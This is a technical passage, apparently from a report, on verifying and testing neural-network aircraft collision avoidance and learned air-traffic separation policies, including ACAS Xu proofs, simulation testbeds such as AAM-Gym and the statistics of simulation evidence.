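| Other aircraft distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores better than a fixed threshold | Proved for 41 networks; no answer for 4 |
| Similar | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1; counterexamples for 35 |
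| Other aircraft directly ahead | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 |
| Other aircraft near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested |
| Large vertical separation, after "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample for the 1 network tested |

The 41 proofs for the first property took about 110 hours, an average of 2.7 hours per network. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so its proofs were not fully guaranteed.

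The researchers judged the 35 counterexamples to the second property harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after a turn advisory they may advise another turn even when the other aircraft is far away. A counterexample shows that the network and the property conflict, but somebody still has to decide which is wrong. An applicant who changes the property after seeing the result should expect the authority to ask why.

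Current tools are much faster. Researchers have held an annual competition for them since 2020, and it includes the same ten properties and 45 networks, arranged as 186 problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that tools now get 116 seconds for each problem, whereas some of the original attempts ran for days. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists many ACAS Xu problems that the fastest tool solved in one to three seconds. The best tools combine limits and case splitting, as in the two-neuron example, and run on graphics processors.

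A verification tool is of little use, however fast, if its proofs are wrong. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems in the main part of the competition and gave one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers. The second- and third-placed tools gave none that were detected. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can miss an error if no other tool exposes it. A developer who relies on such a tool for certification would therefore have to qualify it. The organisers want tools to eventually produce a written proof with each answer, so that others can check it.

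These methods help less with a camera-based traffic detector. One of the competition's problems uses a simplified object detector with images of only 52 by 52 pixels. A proof shows only that the detector still finds the same object after small changes to the pixels of one particular picture.

### Why correct advice can still end in a collision

The properties above concern one output at a time. Suppose a network always outputs a turn command when another aircraft is directly ahead, as the third property in effect requires, but alternates between left and right every second. Each output satisfies the property, but the aircraft flies roughly straight ahead. To show that a system prevents collisions, engineers need a closed-loop analysis, which also includes how the aircraft move and the network's subsequent outputs.

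*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) analyses simplified networks inspired by ACAS X. The method divides the possible encounters into small cells. For each cell, a verification tool finds every advisory the network might give anywhere inside it. The method then calculates which cells the aircraft could be in a moment later, and repeats the process. If no sequence of cells leads to an NMAC, the system is safe under the assumptions made about the aircraft's motion.

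Julian and Kochenderfer proved this for a network that advises turns and for one that advises climbs and descents. When they allowed the aircraft to move less predictably, they found potentially unsafe encounters. They showed that a designer could restore the guarantee by adding penalties in flight or by lowering the penalty for alerts in the underlying model, though the second change would probably produce more alerts. The analysis of turns also fixed the aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 ft per second (about 118 and 110 knots).

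Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, took on the original 45 networks and their full range of speeds. They worked backwards from the collision:

1. Divide all the ways in which two aircraft could come within 500 ft horizontally at the same height into about 1.27 million groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
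3. Run the networks on those earlier positions, rounded to a grid, and keep only the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no positions remain, which means that the group is safe, or until the aircraft are more than 10 nautical miles apart, where the encounter begins.

Bak and Tran made every assumption in the system's favour. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed advice at once, and the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. The search still found a collision within about a minute. To rule out rounding error, the researchers replayed the encounter with the exact positions, and the aircraft collided again.

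The collisions had several causes. In one, a fast aircraft approached a slow one. The slow aircraft began to turn as soon as the system became active but could not get out of the way in time. In another, an aircraft was already moving out of the path of one behind it when the network turned it back. A third collision took 159 seconds to develop. A few seconds before it happened, the bearing of the other aircraft passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the scale the network uses, and its advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right".

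Random simulation would probably have missed some of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters in which the aircraft were at the same height, and found about 17 collisions in every 1.5 million. The equipped aircraft was flying at 452 ft per second or less in all of these collisions, whereas the backward search found one at 882 ft per second. Another 150 million simulations, in which the aircraft started at different heights, produced only about seven collisions.

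The researchers proved safety for one range of speeds, with the equipped aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft per second. The proof took 32 minutes, but it applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs. It also has little practical value, because that range is 592 to 711 knots and the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds only up to 600 knots.

We can conclude little about the safety of the standardised ACAS Xu from either the collisions or the proofs. The networks copied an early prototype, whereas the standardised system combines turns with climbs and descents, coordinates with other aircraft and keeps a much more detailed record of previous advice. Bak and Tran also tested only the networks, so the original table might have failed in some of the same encounters. The method does carry over, because it can find cases where a network that performs well on average in simulation still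 steers an aircraft into a collision.

### Reverting to the table

If the table's answers are correct, engineers can compare the network with the table before flight and store the entries where the two disagree. The aircraft then carries the network and a short list of exceptions. For each situation, a simple program checks the list first and uses the network only if the list has no entry.

Damour and colleagues proposed this hybrid design for ACAS Xu in 2021 (summarised in Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*). They divided the situations into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to check whether the network's advice was consistent with the table throughout each box. The network passed in about 95 or 96 per cent of the boxes, depending on its design, and the team stored table entries for the rest. These entries took up at most 162 kilobytes,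 compared with at least 122 megabytes for the networks. The study covered only aircraft at the same height and one pair of speeds.

Christensen and colleagues, a team at DLR, call the combination a "safety net". They built one for each of two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, and checked the networks at every point of the table's grid. The last row of this table is a calculation added here for comparison (a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte):

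| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Total | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |
| Plain list of the best advice at every point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The DLR team compares its totals with the 4,096 MiB or more that a full ACAS X table needs. This overstates the saving, because the full table covers many more situations and holds a score for every manoeuvre, while these safety nets give only the best manoeuvre. A plain list of the best manoeuvres, at one byte each, would give the same advice at the same grid points and take less memory than either safety net.

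The exceptions are the main problem for climbs and descents, because each takes about 280 bytes. At that size, a list of exceptions is smaller than a plain list of every point only if the network is right at more than 99.6 per cent of points. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB. Compression might also be more useful for the full range of ACAS Xu, which they put at about 1.2 billion points per network. A plain list would then take over a gigabyte per network, but nobody yet knows how often a network would be right on a table that large.

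ACAS X also needs the scores in flight to allow for uncertain positions, coordinate with other aircraft and handle several intruders. A network that outputs only the best manoeuvre cannot support any of this, which is partly why Julian and colleagues trained their networks to reproduce the scores.

The guarantee also applies only at the grid points. The safety net rounds each real situation to the nearest grid point, whereas ACAS X interpolates between them. For turns, the grid has steps of 9 degrees in bearing and up to 8,000 ft in distance, so two quite different encounters may receive the same advice. The boxes in the earlier design avoid this weakness because they cover the space between points.

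The exhaustive check still helps with certification. EASA wants developers to estimate how much worse a network might perform on new inputs. There are no new inputs on the grid, so the DLR team can replace the estimate with an error of zero. It can also use the same data for training and testing, which would normally be a serious mistake. But zero error means only that the advice matches the table, so if the table would turn an aircraft into another's path, the safety net will too.

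### Whether a safeguard lowers the assurance level

A safety net does little to justify giving the network a lower assurance level. A developer might want a lower level because the draft standard for machine learning stops at level C and collision avoidance logic is normally level B. But the safety net corrects errors that engineers found before flight, and nothing checks the network's answer during flight. If a memory fault changes one of the weights, the aircraft will receive the wrong advice even if the safety net's list of exceptions is perfect. The network's output goes straight to the pilot or autopilot, so the network should keep the level of the function it performs.

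The safety net reduces how much the authority has to trust the training. It no longer matters much whether the developer chose a good loss or the right number of neurons, because the comparison with the table would reveal any mistakes at the grid points. But the comparison program becomes critical, since a fault in it could leave a dangerous entry off the list. The developer should also run the comparison on the computer that will be used in flight, where slightly different arithmetic could change the advice. This looks practical, since the larger system would need about half an hour to check all its points at the speeds the DLR team measured on a workstation, though an avionics computer would take longer.

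A conventional component that checked each piece of the network's advice in flight, and could replace it, would make a stronger case for certification. For collision avoidance, it would have to detect a bad climb or turn within a second and find a better one. Software that could do this reliably would itself be a collision avoidance system, such as TCAS. The network might still be useful if it gave fewer needless alerts, but the conventional system would have to meet the safety requirement without it.

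### Safeguards without a reference table

A separation policy trained by reinforcement learning has no table of right answers to check it against, so engineers cannot list its mistakes in advance. They could prove simple properties, for example that the policy never turns an aircraft towards another one close by. But each additional aircraft adds several inputs, which makes these proofs harder, and no set of such properties would show that 20 aircraft stay apart for the next ten minutes.

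Other safeguards need no reference table. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that was tested on a modified F-16 fighter. It needs a model of how the aircraft moves, a measure of whether the aircraft is within its limits, and a backup manoeuvre such as returning to level flight. The software continually calculates whether the backup manoeuvre would still keep the aircraft safe. The pilot has full control while the safety margin is large. As the margin shrinks, the software gradually mixes in the backup manoeuvre, and it takes over completely if necessary. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, it enforced limits on altitude, position and acceleration, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

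Those limits are fixed, but other aircraft move. Level flight is a sensible backup when the danger is the ground, but with 12 aircraft in a sector it may lead to a conflict. Whether a backup manoeuvre is safe depends on what the other 11 aircraft do, including how quickly their pilots respond and whether they need backup manoeuvres too. The safeguard must also act minutes ahead, because last-minute collision avoidance does not count when assessing the safety of separation.

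One workable design would always keep an escape route available to every aircraft, such as a free altitude. Conventional software would block any instruction that removed an aircraft's escape route, and would order the aircraft to take that route if the learned policy failed to resolve a conflict. The policy would then choose only among instructions the software had found safe, so its mistakes would mostly cause delay. That would be a good argument for assigning the policy a lower assurance level. This design would reduce capacity, because other traffic could not use the altitudes kept free. The conventional software would also have to be able to detect and resolve every conflict without the policy, so the developer would need to build and certify a complete separation service before adding the learned one.

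## Comparing learned separation systems in a simulation testbed

Researchers cannot yet prove that a learned separation policy is safe, so they judge it mainly by simulating traffic. Most groups design their own tests, but a testbed lets them all use the same one. Learned separation also has no performance requirement yet, and regulators could use a testbed to work one out.

### What a testbed fixes

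The organisers of a testbed decide in advance on the scenarios (routes, aircraft and departure times), the information a policy receives, the instructions it can give, and the metrics, such as what counts as a near mid-air collision (NMAC). They also supply a baseline, such as aircraft that ignore each other. Developers then change only the policy, so they can attribute any difference in the results to it.

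When each group makes these choices for itself, the same event can count differently. Suppose two drones pass 120 metres apart at the same height. Brittain and colleagues would count an NMAC, because their 2022 limit was 150 metres. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, would count only a loss of well clear, because their limits are 100 metres for an NMAC and 500 metres for well clear. Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024), in *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training*, would count nothing, because their only horizontal limit is 50 metres.

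All three groups used BlueSky, an open-source traffic simulator from Delft University of Technology, but sharing a simulator is not enough to make their results comparable. Their traffic also differed. Sharifi and colleagues simulated 20 drones on four delivery routes, while the Delft researchers tested their policies with up to 2,473 aircraft at once in an area 6 km across.

A risk ratio does not cancel out these differences, although it compares results with and without the policy in the same traffic. For example, a policy that can only change an aircraft's speed cannot resolve a head-on encounter, so it will get a worse ratio in a scenario with many head-on encounters than in one where aircraft mostly merge or overtake.

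Other fields dealt with this problem earlier. Self-driving car researchers compare algorithms in the CARLA simulator, and OpenAI Gym gave reinforcement learning standard problems and a standard way to connect algorithms to them. In 2022, MIT Lincoln Laboratory proposed AAM-Gym, which applies the same idea to advanced air mobility (AAM), meaning air taxis and other new forms of air transport.

AAM-Gym is a layer on top of BlueSky, a simulator that models how aircraft move. A user picks a problem, such as separation in air-taxi corridors, and connects any algorithm that follows the OpenAI Gym conventions. A program called UAMToolkit generates flights from estimated passenger demand. Users can add real traffic from the OpenSky Network, which collects the positions that aircraft broadcast. Configuration files hold the settings, which makes it easier for another team to repeat the experiment.

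### The New York experiment

Brittain and colleagues demonstrated AAM-Gym with simulated air taxis over New York. The aircraft flew between 29 landing sites along existing helicopter routes, in vertically stacked lanes. UAMToolkit assigned each aircraft a cruising speed between 87 and 150 knots and kept aircraft from meeting head-on between the same two sites. Most of the remaining danger came from faster aircraft catching slower ones and from routes that crossed or merged.

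Each aircraft ran the policy for itself. It received the positions, heights and speeds of nearby aircraft, along with their next two waypoints, and could slow down, hold its speed or speed up. At every step it received a reward with three parts:

- a penalty for being close to the nearest aircraft, at a distance of d metres: −1 if d is below 150, −1 + 0.0003 × d if d is between 150 and 3,000, and 0 beyond that;
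- −0.001 if it changed speed;
- −0.001 for each step in the air, to discourage hovering.

The first penalty is 0.1 just inside 3,000 metres, 0.7 at 1,000 metres and 0.955 just outside 150 metres. Crossing the NMAC boundary therefore adds only 0.045 per step. The reward strongly favours keeping aircraft kilometres apart but penalises an NMAC barely more than a pass just outside the limit. The penalty for one step at 1,000 metres also equals the penalty for 700 speed changes, so the reward does little to discourage unnecessary speed changes.

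The researchers compared three learned policies. Two were versions of D2MAV-A, an algorithm designed to separate airliners en route. It uses an attention network that weights each nearby aircraft by importance, so it can handle any number of them. The two versions differed in whether the part of the network that chooses actions shared layers with the part that estimates future reward. The third policy was a double deep Q-network, a general-purpose method best known for playing Atari games.

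Each policy trained for 100 hours on a single scenario, in which 100 aircraft flew over a period of 25 minutes. The researchers then stopped the training and ran each policy 100 times on that scenario and 100 times on a new one, with 678 aircraft over five hours. The baseline was aircraft that followed their flight plans and never reacted to each other. The table gives average ratios, with the standard deviation for NMACs:

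| Policy | Risk ratio, training scenario | Risk ratio, unseen scenario | Loss-of-well-clear ratio, training | Loss-of-well-clear ratio, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2MAV-A, separate layers | 0.0107 ± 0.0343 | 0.4875 ± 0.0303 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| D2MAV-A, shared layers | 0.2443 ± 0.146 | 0.5926 ± 0.0648 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Double deep Q-network | 0.4706 ± 0.0 | 0.5694 ± 0.0 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

### Why the best score was misleading

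The best policy prevented almost 99 per cent of NMACs in the traffic it had trained on, but only about half in the new traffic. A regulator who had seen only the first result might have approved it. ASTM's limit of 0.30 was written for drones that avoid crewed aircraft, not for air taxis, but as a rough comparison, the policy would have met it easily in the training traffic and clearly exceeded it in the new traffic.

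The new scenario averaged 2.3 aircraft per minute, compared with 4 in training, so it was not obviously harder, although traffic may have bunched at busy times. The more likely explanation is that the policy had learned to handle those particular 100 flights. Groot, Leto and colleagues (2024), in *BlueSky-Gym*, point out that a policy trained on a fixed set of scenarios often memorises a sequence of actions instead of learning the general task.

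Tests of earlier versions of D2MAV-A had the same weakness. Aircraft started from the same positions in every run in both *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller* (2019) and Brittain, Yang and Wei's *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2020).

Even a ranking of the policies can be misleading if it is based on familiar traffic. On the training scenario, the shared-layer version of D2MAV-A had about half the risk ratio of the Q-network. The Q-network was slightly ahead on the unseen scenario, but the margin was too small to show that it was better.

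The Q-network's standard deviation is zero in both scenarios. The traffic was the same every time, and the trained network evidently gave the same instructions every time, so the simulator replayed one set of flights 100 times. A ratio of 0.4706 could come from 8 NMACs with the policy and 17 without it. In that case, the 100 runs would repeat the same 8 events rather than produce 800 independent ones. The D2MAV-A results vary, probably because that policy chooses its actions partly at random. But the traffic was still the same in every run, so this variation doesn't show how the results would change on another day.

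All these ratios also depend on limits the researchers chose, 150 metres for an NMAC and 450 metres for a loss of well clear. Brittain and colleagues note that there was no agreed definition of well clear for this kind of traffic, so they made both limits adjustable. The reward uses straight-line distance, so an air taxi flying 120 metres directly above another receives the full penalty, although the conventional NMAC definition requires a vertical distance of 100 ft (30 metres) or less.

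### Learned policies and testbeds since 2022

Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden (2023) used AAM-Gym again in *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*, this time with a new policy, SACD-A. SACD-A could change altitude as well as speed, and it trained on about nine times as much simulated experience as D2MAV-A. The researchers adopted the conventional NMAC distances and changed the reward so that the penalty jumps from about 0.085 just outside the NMAC distance to 1 inside it.

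They generated 20 days of traffic with fleets of different sizes and tested each policy on 100 randomly chosen three-hour periods. This is much better than repeating one scenario, but the periods appear to come from a single day. A day has only eight non-overlapping three-hour periods, so many of the 100 must have shared flights.

When at least 95 per cent of aircraft carried SACD-A, the risk ratio was 0.05. When 75 per cent or fewer carried a learned policy, the older D2MAV-A did better than SACD-A. SACD-A's ratio worsened as more aircraft lost the ability to receive information about their neighbours, but it performed well despite errors in reported positions, even outperforming D2MAV-A with perfect information.

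Traffic density matters in training too. Groot and colleagues trained policies to guide drones up and down through layers of cruising traffic. Policies trained in denser traffic did better in light traffic than those trained in light traffic. The researchers suggest that conflicts are so rare in light traffic that a policy sees too few to learn from. Developers may therefore want to train policies in unrealistically crowded airspace, even if the regulator tests them at normal densities.

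Other groups have built open testbeds. BlueSky-Gym, released by a Delft team in 2024, offers seven standard problems, including merging with other traffic and crossing a busy sector. It generates a new random scenario for each run to prevent memorising. The team compared four common algorithms by reward, not by NMACs or delay, and none was best on every problem. The first release let a policy control only one aircraft at a time. *Towards a Standardized Reinforcement Learning Framework for AAM Contingency Management* (2023) extended AAM-Gym to in-flight emergencies and other contingencies. Project Bluebird's simulated copy of British airspace includes test scenarios certified by a regulator, according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026).

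Many recent studies still use their own set-ups. The table compares the work of Sharifi and colleagues with two other studies, *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (Murthy, Gao and colleagues, 2025) and *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026). All three used BlueSky.

| Study | Traffic | What the policy changes | Limits |
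|---|---|---|---|
| Murthy and colleagues | 136 air taxis over Austin, Texas | Altitude | 150 m for a loss of separation |
| Aziz and Wei | Up to 20 air taxis in a sector about 60 nautical miles across | Speed | 500 ft for an NMAC, 5 nautical miles for a loss of separation |
| Sharifi and colleagues | 20 delivery drones near Dallas | Speed | 100 m for an NMAC, 500 m for a loss of well clear |

Murthy and colleagues took their main results from the scenario used in training, but they also ran a separate check with 20 random variations of the traffic. A policy trained on one variation averaged 0.68 losses of separation on that variation and 0.94 on variations it had not seen. With 10 or more training variations, the gap disappeared. This shows that the policy could handle new departure times and different numbers of aircraft on each route, but all 20 variations used the same routes, so the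 check did not test whether it could handle a new city.

The same study shows why the choice of baseline matters. The researchers compared a learned policy, also designed to reduce noise, with a simple rule that made aircraft take turns at each intersection. The rule produced no losses of separation, while the learned policy averaged 4.30 per scenario. But the rule made aircraft hover for an average of 93 seconds, and their journeys took 635 seconds instead of 585. The learned policy might have looked like a clear success if it had been compared only with aircraft that never react.

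Aziz and Wei trained a policy on pairs of routes that crossed at random angles, then tested it on three unfamiliar layouts. Their preferred version averaged between 0 and 0.003 NMACs per run on these layouts, compared with 0.005 to 0.012 for an older attention-based design. But on randomly generated routes, aircraft spent slightly more time too close together than with the older design. Aziz and Wei suggest that changing speed is not enough to resolve such conflicts. They do not report how many NMACs would have happened without a policy, so readers cannot calculate a risk ratio from their results.

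Sharifi and colleagues studied what happens when two companies share the same airspace. Each company's drones used either a learned policy, trained separately from the other company's, or a set of written rules:

| Drones and policies | NMACs per run | Average flight time, first and second company |
|---|---|---|
| Identical drones, both using rules | 0.53 | 5.05 and 5.05 minutes |
| Identical drones, both learned | 0.30 | 7.42 and 7.54 minutes |
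| Identical drones, one learned and one using rules | 0.14 | 5.46 and 5.02 minutes |
| Different drones, both using rules | 0.77 | 5.88 and 7.13 minutes |
| Different drones, both learned | 0.22 | 7.23 and 8.94 minutes |
| Different drones, one learned and one using rules | 0.006 | 6.58 and 7.60 minutes |

When both fleets flew identical drones, pairing two learned policies led to 43 per cent fewer NMACs than pairing two sets of rules, but flights took almost 50 per cent longer. The researchers call the learned policies more efficient, despite the longer flights, because they earned more reward. The safest combination was a learned policy in one fleet and rules in the other. A regulator that scores a policy's safety therefore has to specify what the other aircraft use.

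Researchers are also trying language models. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) found that an untuned model had a high NMAC rate when it controlled small drones in BlueSky, and that further training on decisions labelled by people worked best. Some tests are still small. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) tested each method for managing merging and crossing air taxis on 25 random runs. A policy that fails in one run out of 20 has a 28 per cent chance of completing 25 runs without a failure.

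### How a regulator could derive a requirement

A regulator could start by choosing the separation distance, using the method used to define "well clear" for drones. That method would also work for air taxis, and the result would not depend on any developer's policy, because the aircraft in its simulations do not avoid each other.

The regulator would then run several policies and at least one simple rule at different distances, traffic densities and levels of equipage (the share of aircraft that carry the software). Developers might have to retrain their policies for each distance. In AAM-Gym's 2022 reward, for example, the NMAC distance affects training, while the well-clear distance affects only scoring.

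Suppose this produces the following results for a network with 60 air taxis in the air, all equipped. The numbers are invented:

| Separation distance | NMACs per 100,000 flight hours | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 40 | 0.5 minutes |
| 450 m | 15 | 1 minute |
| 600 m | 8 | 2.5 minutes |
| 750 m | 7 | 6 minutes |

If the collision target allows 10 NMACs per 100,000 hours and the regulator accepts an average delay of up to 3 minutes, only 600 metres meets both. Suppose the delay at 600 metres rises to 7 minutes with 90 aircraft, and the NMAC rate rises to 14 when only 80 per cent of aircraft are equipped. The requirement then has to set a distance and also limit the number of aircraft and the share without equipment.

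These results also depend on the policies tested. If all of them are poor, the regulator may conclude that air taxis need more space than they do. The regulator should therefore set the limit on NMACs according to the risk the public will accept, not the best score so far, and repeat the exercise when better policies appear.

The regulator should next compare the learned system with ACAS sXu, the standardised collision avoidance system for small drones. If a learned policy for drones leaves more NMACs than ACAS sXu does, its developer would have to justify using it. The regulator should run each system alone, because separation has to be safe without collision avoidance, and then run them together to check that their instructions don't conflict. Larger air taxis would need a different baseline, such as ACAS Xr once its standard is ready.

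Finally, the regulator would publish the pass mark and the range of conditions in the test, but keep some of the scenarios secret. Researchers and standards bodies have already carried out parts of this procedure:

| Step | Closest example | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the separation distance | Definition of "well clear" for drones | Completed and adopted in a standard, but not for learned separation |
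| Vary traffic density | SACD-A in AAM-Gym; the Delft study of drones | Completed as research |
| Vary equipage | SACD-A in AAM-Gym | Completed as research |
| Plot safety against delay | The Austin study | One learned policy and one rule, which gives two points and not a curve |
| Compare with ACAS sXu | AAM-Gym | Proposed in 2022, but not part of the 2022 or 2023 experiments |
| Test on secret scenarios | AAM-Gym's scenario with 678 aircraft | New to the policy, but written by the researchers who tested it |
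| Publish a pass mark | ASTM's limits of 0.30 and 0.50 | Covers drones avoiding crewed aircraft, not separation minutes ahead |

### Whether a regulator could trust the test

Developers may tune their policies to the test, even without cheating. If an unsafe policy has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, a developer who submits 20 independently trained versions has a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Random scenarios are harder to memorise, but a policy can still exploit features they all share, such as straight routes.

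The regulator can limit the number of attempts and use new secret scenarios each time. A developer whose policy fails will need to know why, so the regulator could release the scenarios that caused the failure and replace them. This requires a steady supply of new scenarios. *AirTrafficGen* (2025) describes using language models to write them. In its benchmarks, the models are asked for traffic in which the aircraft do not interact. A separation test also needs carefully planned conflicts, so a specialist would still have to check each scenario.

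Critics might also object that people who build a testbed often have a stake in the results. Brittain is the first author of the AAM-Gym paper and helped create D2MAV-A, and two co-authors have worked on ACAS sXu. They have the expertise to build a good test, but their choice of scenarios, limits and metrics could unintentionally favour their own systems.

ACAS X raised a similar problem. Its developers ran many of the simulations themselves, but they reported the results to RTCA and EUROCAE committees, and other organisations ran their own evaluations. A committee could similarly own the testbed, while the regulator keeps the secret scenarios and runs the final test. Open code would let competitors look for settings that favour one design. BlueSky and BlueSky-Gym are already open, and Murthy and colleagues have published the code for their test environment. Brittain and colleagues also conclude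 in their SACD-A paper that a standards community would have to form to validate such an algorithm.

The hardest objection to answer is that the simulations are unrealistic. In the New York experiment, aircraft appeared above their departure site at the right altitude, because nobody yet knew how air taxis would take off and land. Aziz and Wei assumed that every aircraft had accurate information and that no messages were lost. In the Delft study of drones, cruising aircraft never reacted to other aircraft. Demand is also uncertain. The 2022 experiment assumed air taxis would take 1 per cent of New York's taxi trips, and the 2023 experiment assumed 5 per cent.

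Researchers can add these complications one at a time and measure the effect of each, as the SACD-A team did with position errors and lost communications. That team names weather and delayed responses as the next to add. A second simulator, written by different people, would show whether a result depends on details of the first. The ACAS X team used data from test flights to correct its simulations, and air-taxi developers could do the same once they have enough aircraft flying.

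Until then, a failure in simulation is more informative than a pass. A policy that prevents only half of NMACs with perfect information and no wind is unlikely to do better in real conditions, so a regulator can reject it without a more realistic simulator. A policy that passes still needs to be tested under harder conditions.

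## Judging whether simulation evidence is enough

A policy that passes its simulated tests may still be unsafe, either because there were too few tests to reveal a rare failure or because the simulator differs from real traffic. Developers can reduce the risk of missing a rare failure by running more simulations, but they can reduce the risk from an inaccurate simulator only by comparing it with something outside it.

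### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If each independent trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. A developer who sees no failures in 3 ÷ p trials can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is below p. To show that it is below one in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

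Showing by flight testing that a system meets a limit of one collision in a billion flight hours would take 3 billion flight hours without a collision. Ten test aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 100,000 years. Katz and colleagues put worldwide jet traffic at more than 75 million flight hours a year, so even if every jet carried the system, the test would take about 40 years. A single collision in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

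Flight testing is still insufficient if we count encounters instead of hours. If the ACAS Xa team's 279 scripted encounters had been a random sample and none had ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC), the team could have concluded only that the probability of an NMAC was below 1.1 per cent per encounter. In one large set of simulated encounters, the probability was about one-sixtieth of that.

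### Simulating only close encounters

Most flight hours contain no close encounter, so simulating them reveals little about a collision avoidance system. Engineers can skip them if they know how often encounters happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft has one close encounter every 10,000 flight hours and that one in ten NMACs is a collision. The limit of one collision in a billion hours then works out as follows:

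| Step | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|
| Collisions | 1 per billion flight hours |
| NMACs | 1 per 100 million flight hours |
| NMACs in close encounters | 1 per 10,000 encounters |

The developer now needs 30,000 simulated encounters without an NMAC. At a minute each, that is 500 hours of flight instead of 3 billion. But the number needed depends on how often encounters occur, which has to be estimated from real traffic. If they are ten times as common, the developer needs 300,000 of them.

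This shortcut works less well for separation, because the developer has to simulate several minutes of traffic before any close encounter. Sixty aircraft flying for an hour provide 60 flight hours, but those hours aren't independent, because one badly handled conflict can cause several more.

### How precise a risk ratio is

In practice, a large simulation will produce some NMACs, and the precision of the result depends on how many. A count of N independent events has a standard error of about √N. The relative error is therefore about 1 ÷ √N, so halving it takes four times as many events. It is 10 per cent with 100 events and 1 per cent with 10,000.

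A risk ratio contains two counts, and the smaller one usually contributes most of the error. If a is the number of NMACs with the system and b the number without it, the relative error of the ratio is roughly

√(1 ÷ a + 1 ÷ b)

All three results below give a risk ratio of 0.2:

| NMACs with the system | NMACs without it | Approximate 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 0.07 to 0.59 |
| 40 | 200 | 0.14 to 0.28 |
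| 400 | 2,000 | 0.18 to 0.22 |

Only the second result shows that a system meets ASTM's limit of 0.30. With the first, the true ratio could be nearly twice that limit. These ranges assume that the two counts come from separate encounters. Engineers normally run the same encounters with and without the system, which makes the ranges somewhat narrower. A better system needs a longer test because it produces fewer NMACs to count.

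Precision is not the same as accuracy, as results from the development of ACAS X illustrate. *Adaptive Stress Testing* reproduces MIT Lincoln Laboratory's comparison of a prototype of ACAS Xa with TCAS on three sets of encounters. The last two columns are calculated here, on the assumption that every encounter counts equally:

| Encounter set | Encounters | NMACs per 10,000, TCAS | NMACs per 10,000, ACAS Xa | ACAS Xa ÷ TCAS | Relative error |
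|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 6.0 million | 2.18 | 1.74 | 0.80 | 4% |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 4.36 | 3.63 | 0.83 | 1% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 0.46 | 3% |

ACAS Xa had 17 to 54 per cent fewer NMACs, depending on the set of encounters. The sampling errors are far too small to explain that range, so most of it must come from differences between the sets. Running another 75 million encounters from the second set would not show which figure applies to real traffic.

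### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of simulations needed by generating dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and giving each one less weight. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous, for example because the other aircraft turns at the last moment, and the system fails in 1 per cent of dangerous encounters and never in ordinary ones. The true probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is then 1 in 100,000 per encounter.

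A direct simulation of 100,000 encounters would produce one NMAC on average, and would have a 37 per cent chance of producing none. If the developer makes half the encounters hard, the 50,000 hard ones will produce about 500 NMACs. Because hard encounters make up 50 per cent of this sample instead of 0.1 per cent, each NMAC counts as 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. The weighted total is 500 × 0.002 = 1 NMAC in 100,000 encounters, which matches the direct simulation's average, with a relative error of about 4.5 per cent. A direct simulation would need 50 million encounters for the same precision.

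The method can badly underestimate the probability of an NMAC if the developer misjudges which encounters are dangerous. Suppose the system also fails in one ordinary encounter in 20,000, which raises the true probability to about 6 in 100,000, but the developer is sure that ordinary encounters are safe and draws 99 per cent of the sample from hard ones. The remaining 1,000 ordinary encounters have a 95 per cent chance of containing no NMAC. In that case, the developer will count about 990 NMACs, all in hard encounters, and report a probability of 1 in 100,000, a sixth of the true value, with an apparent error of 3 per cent.

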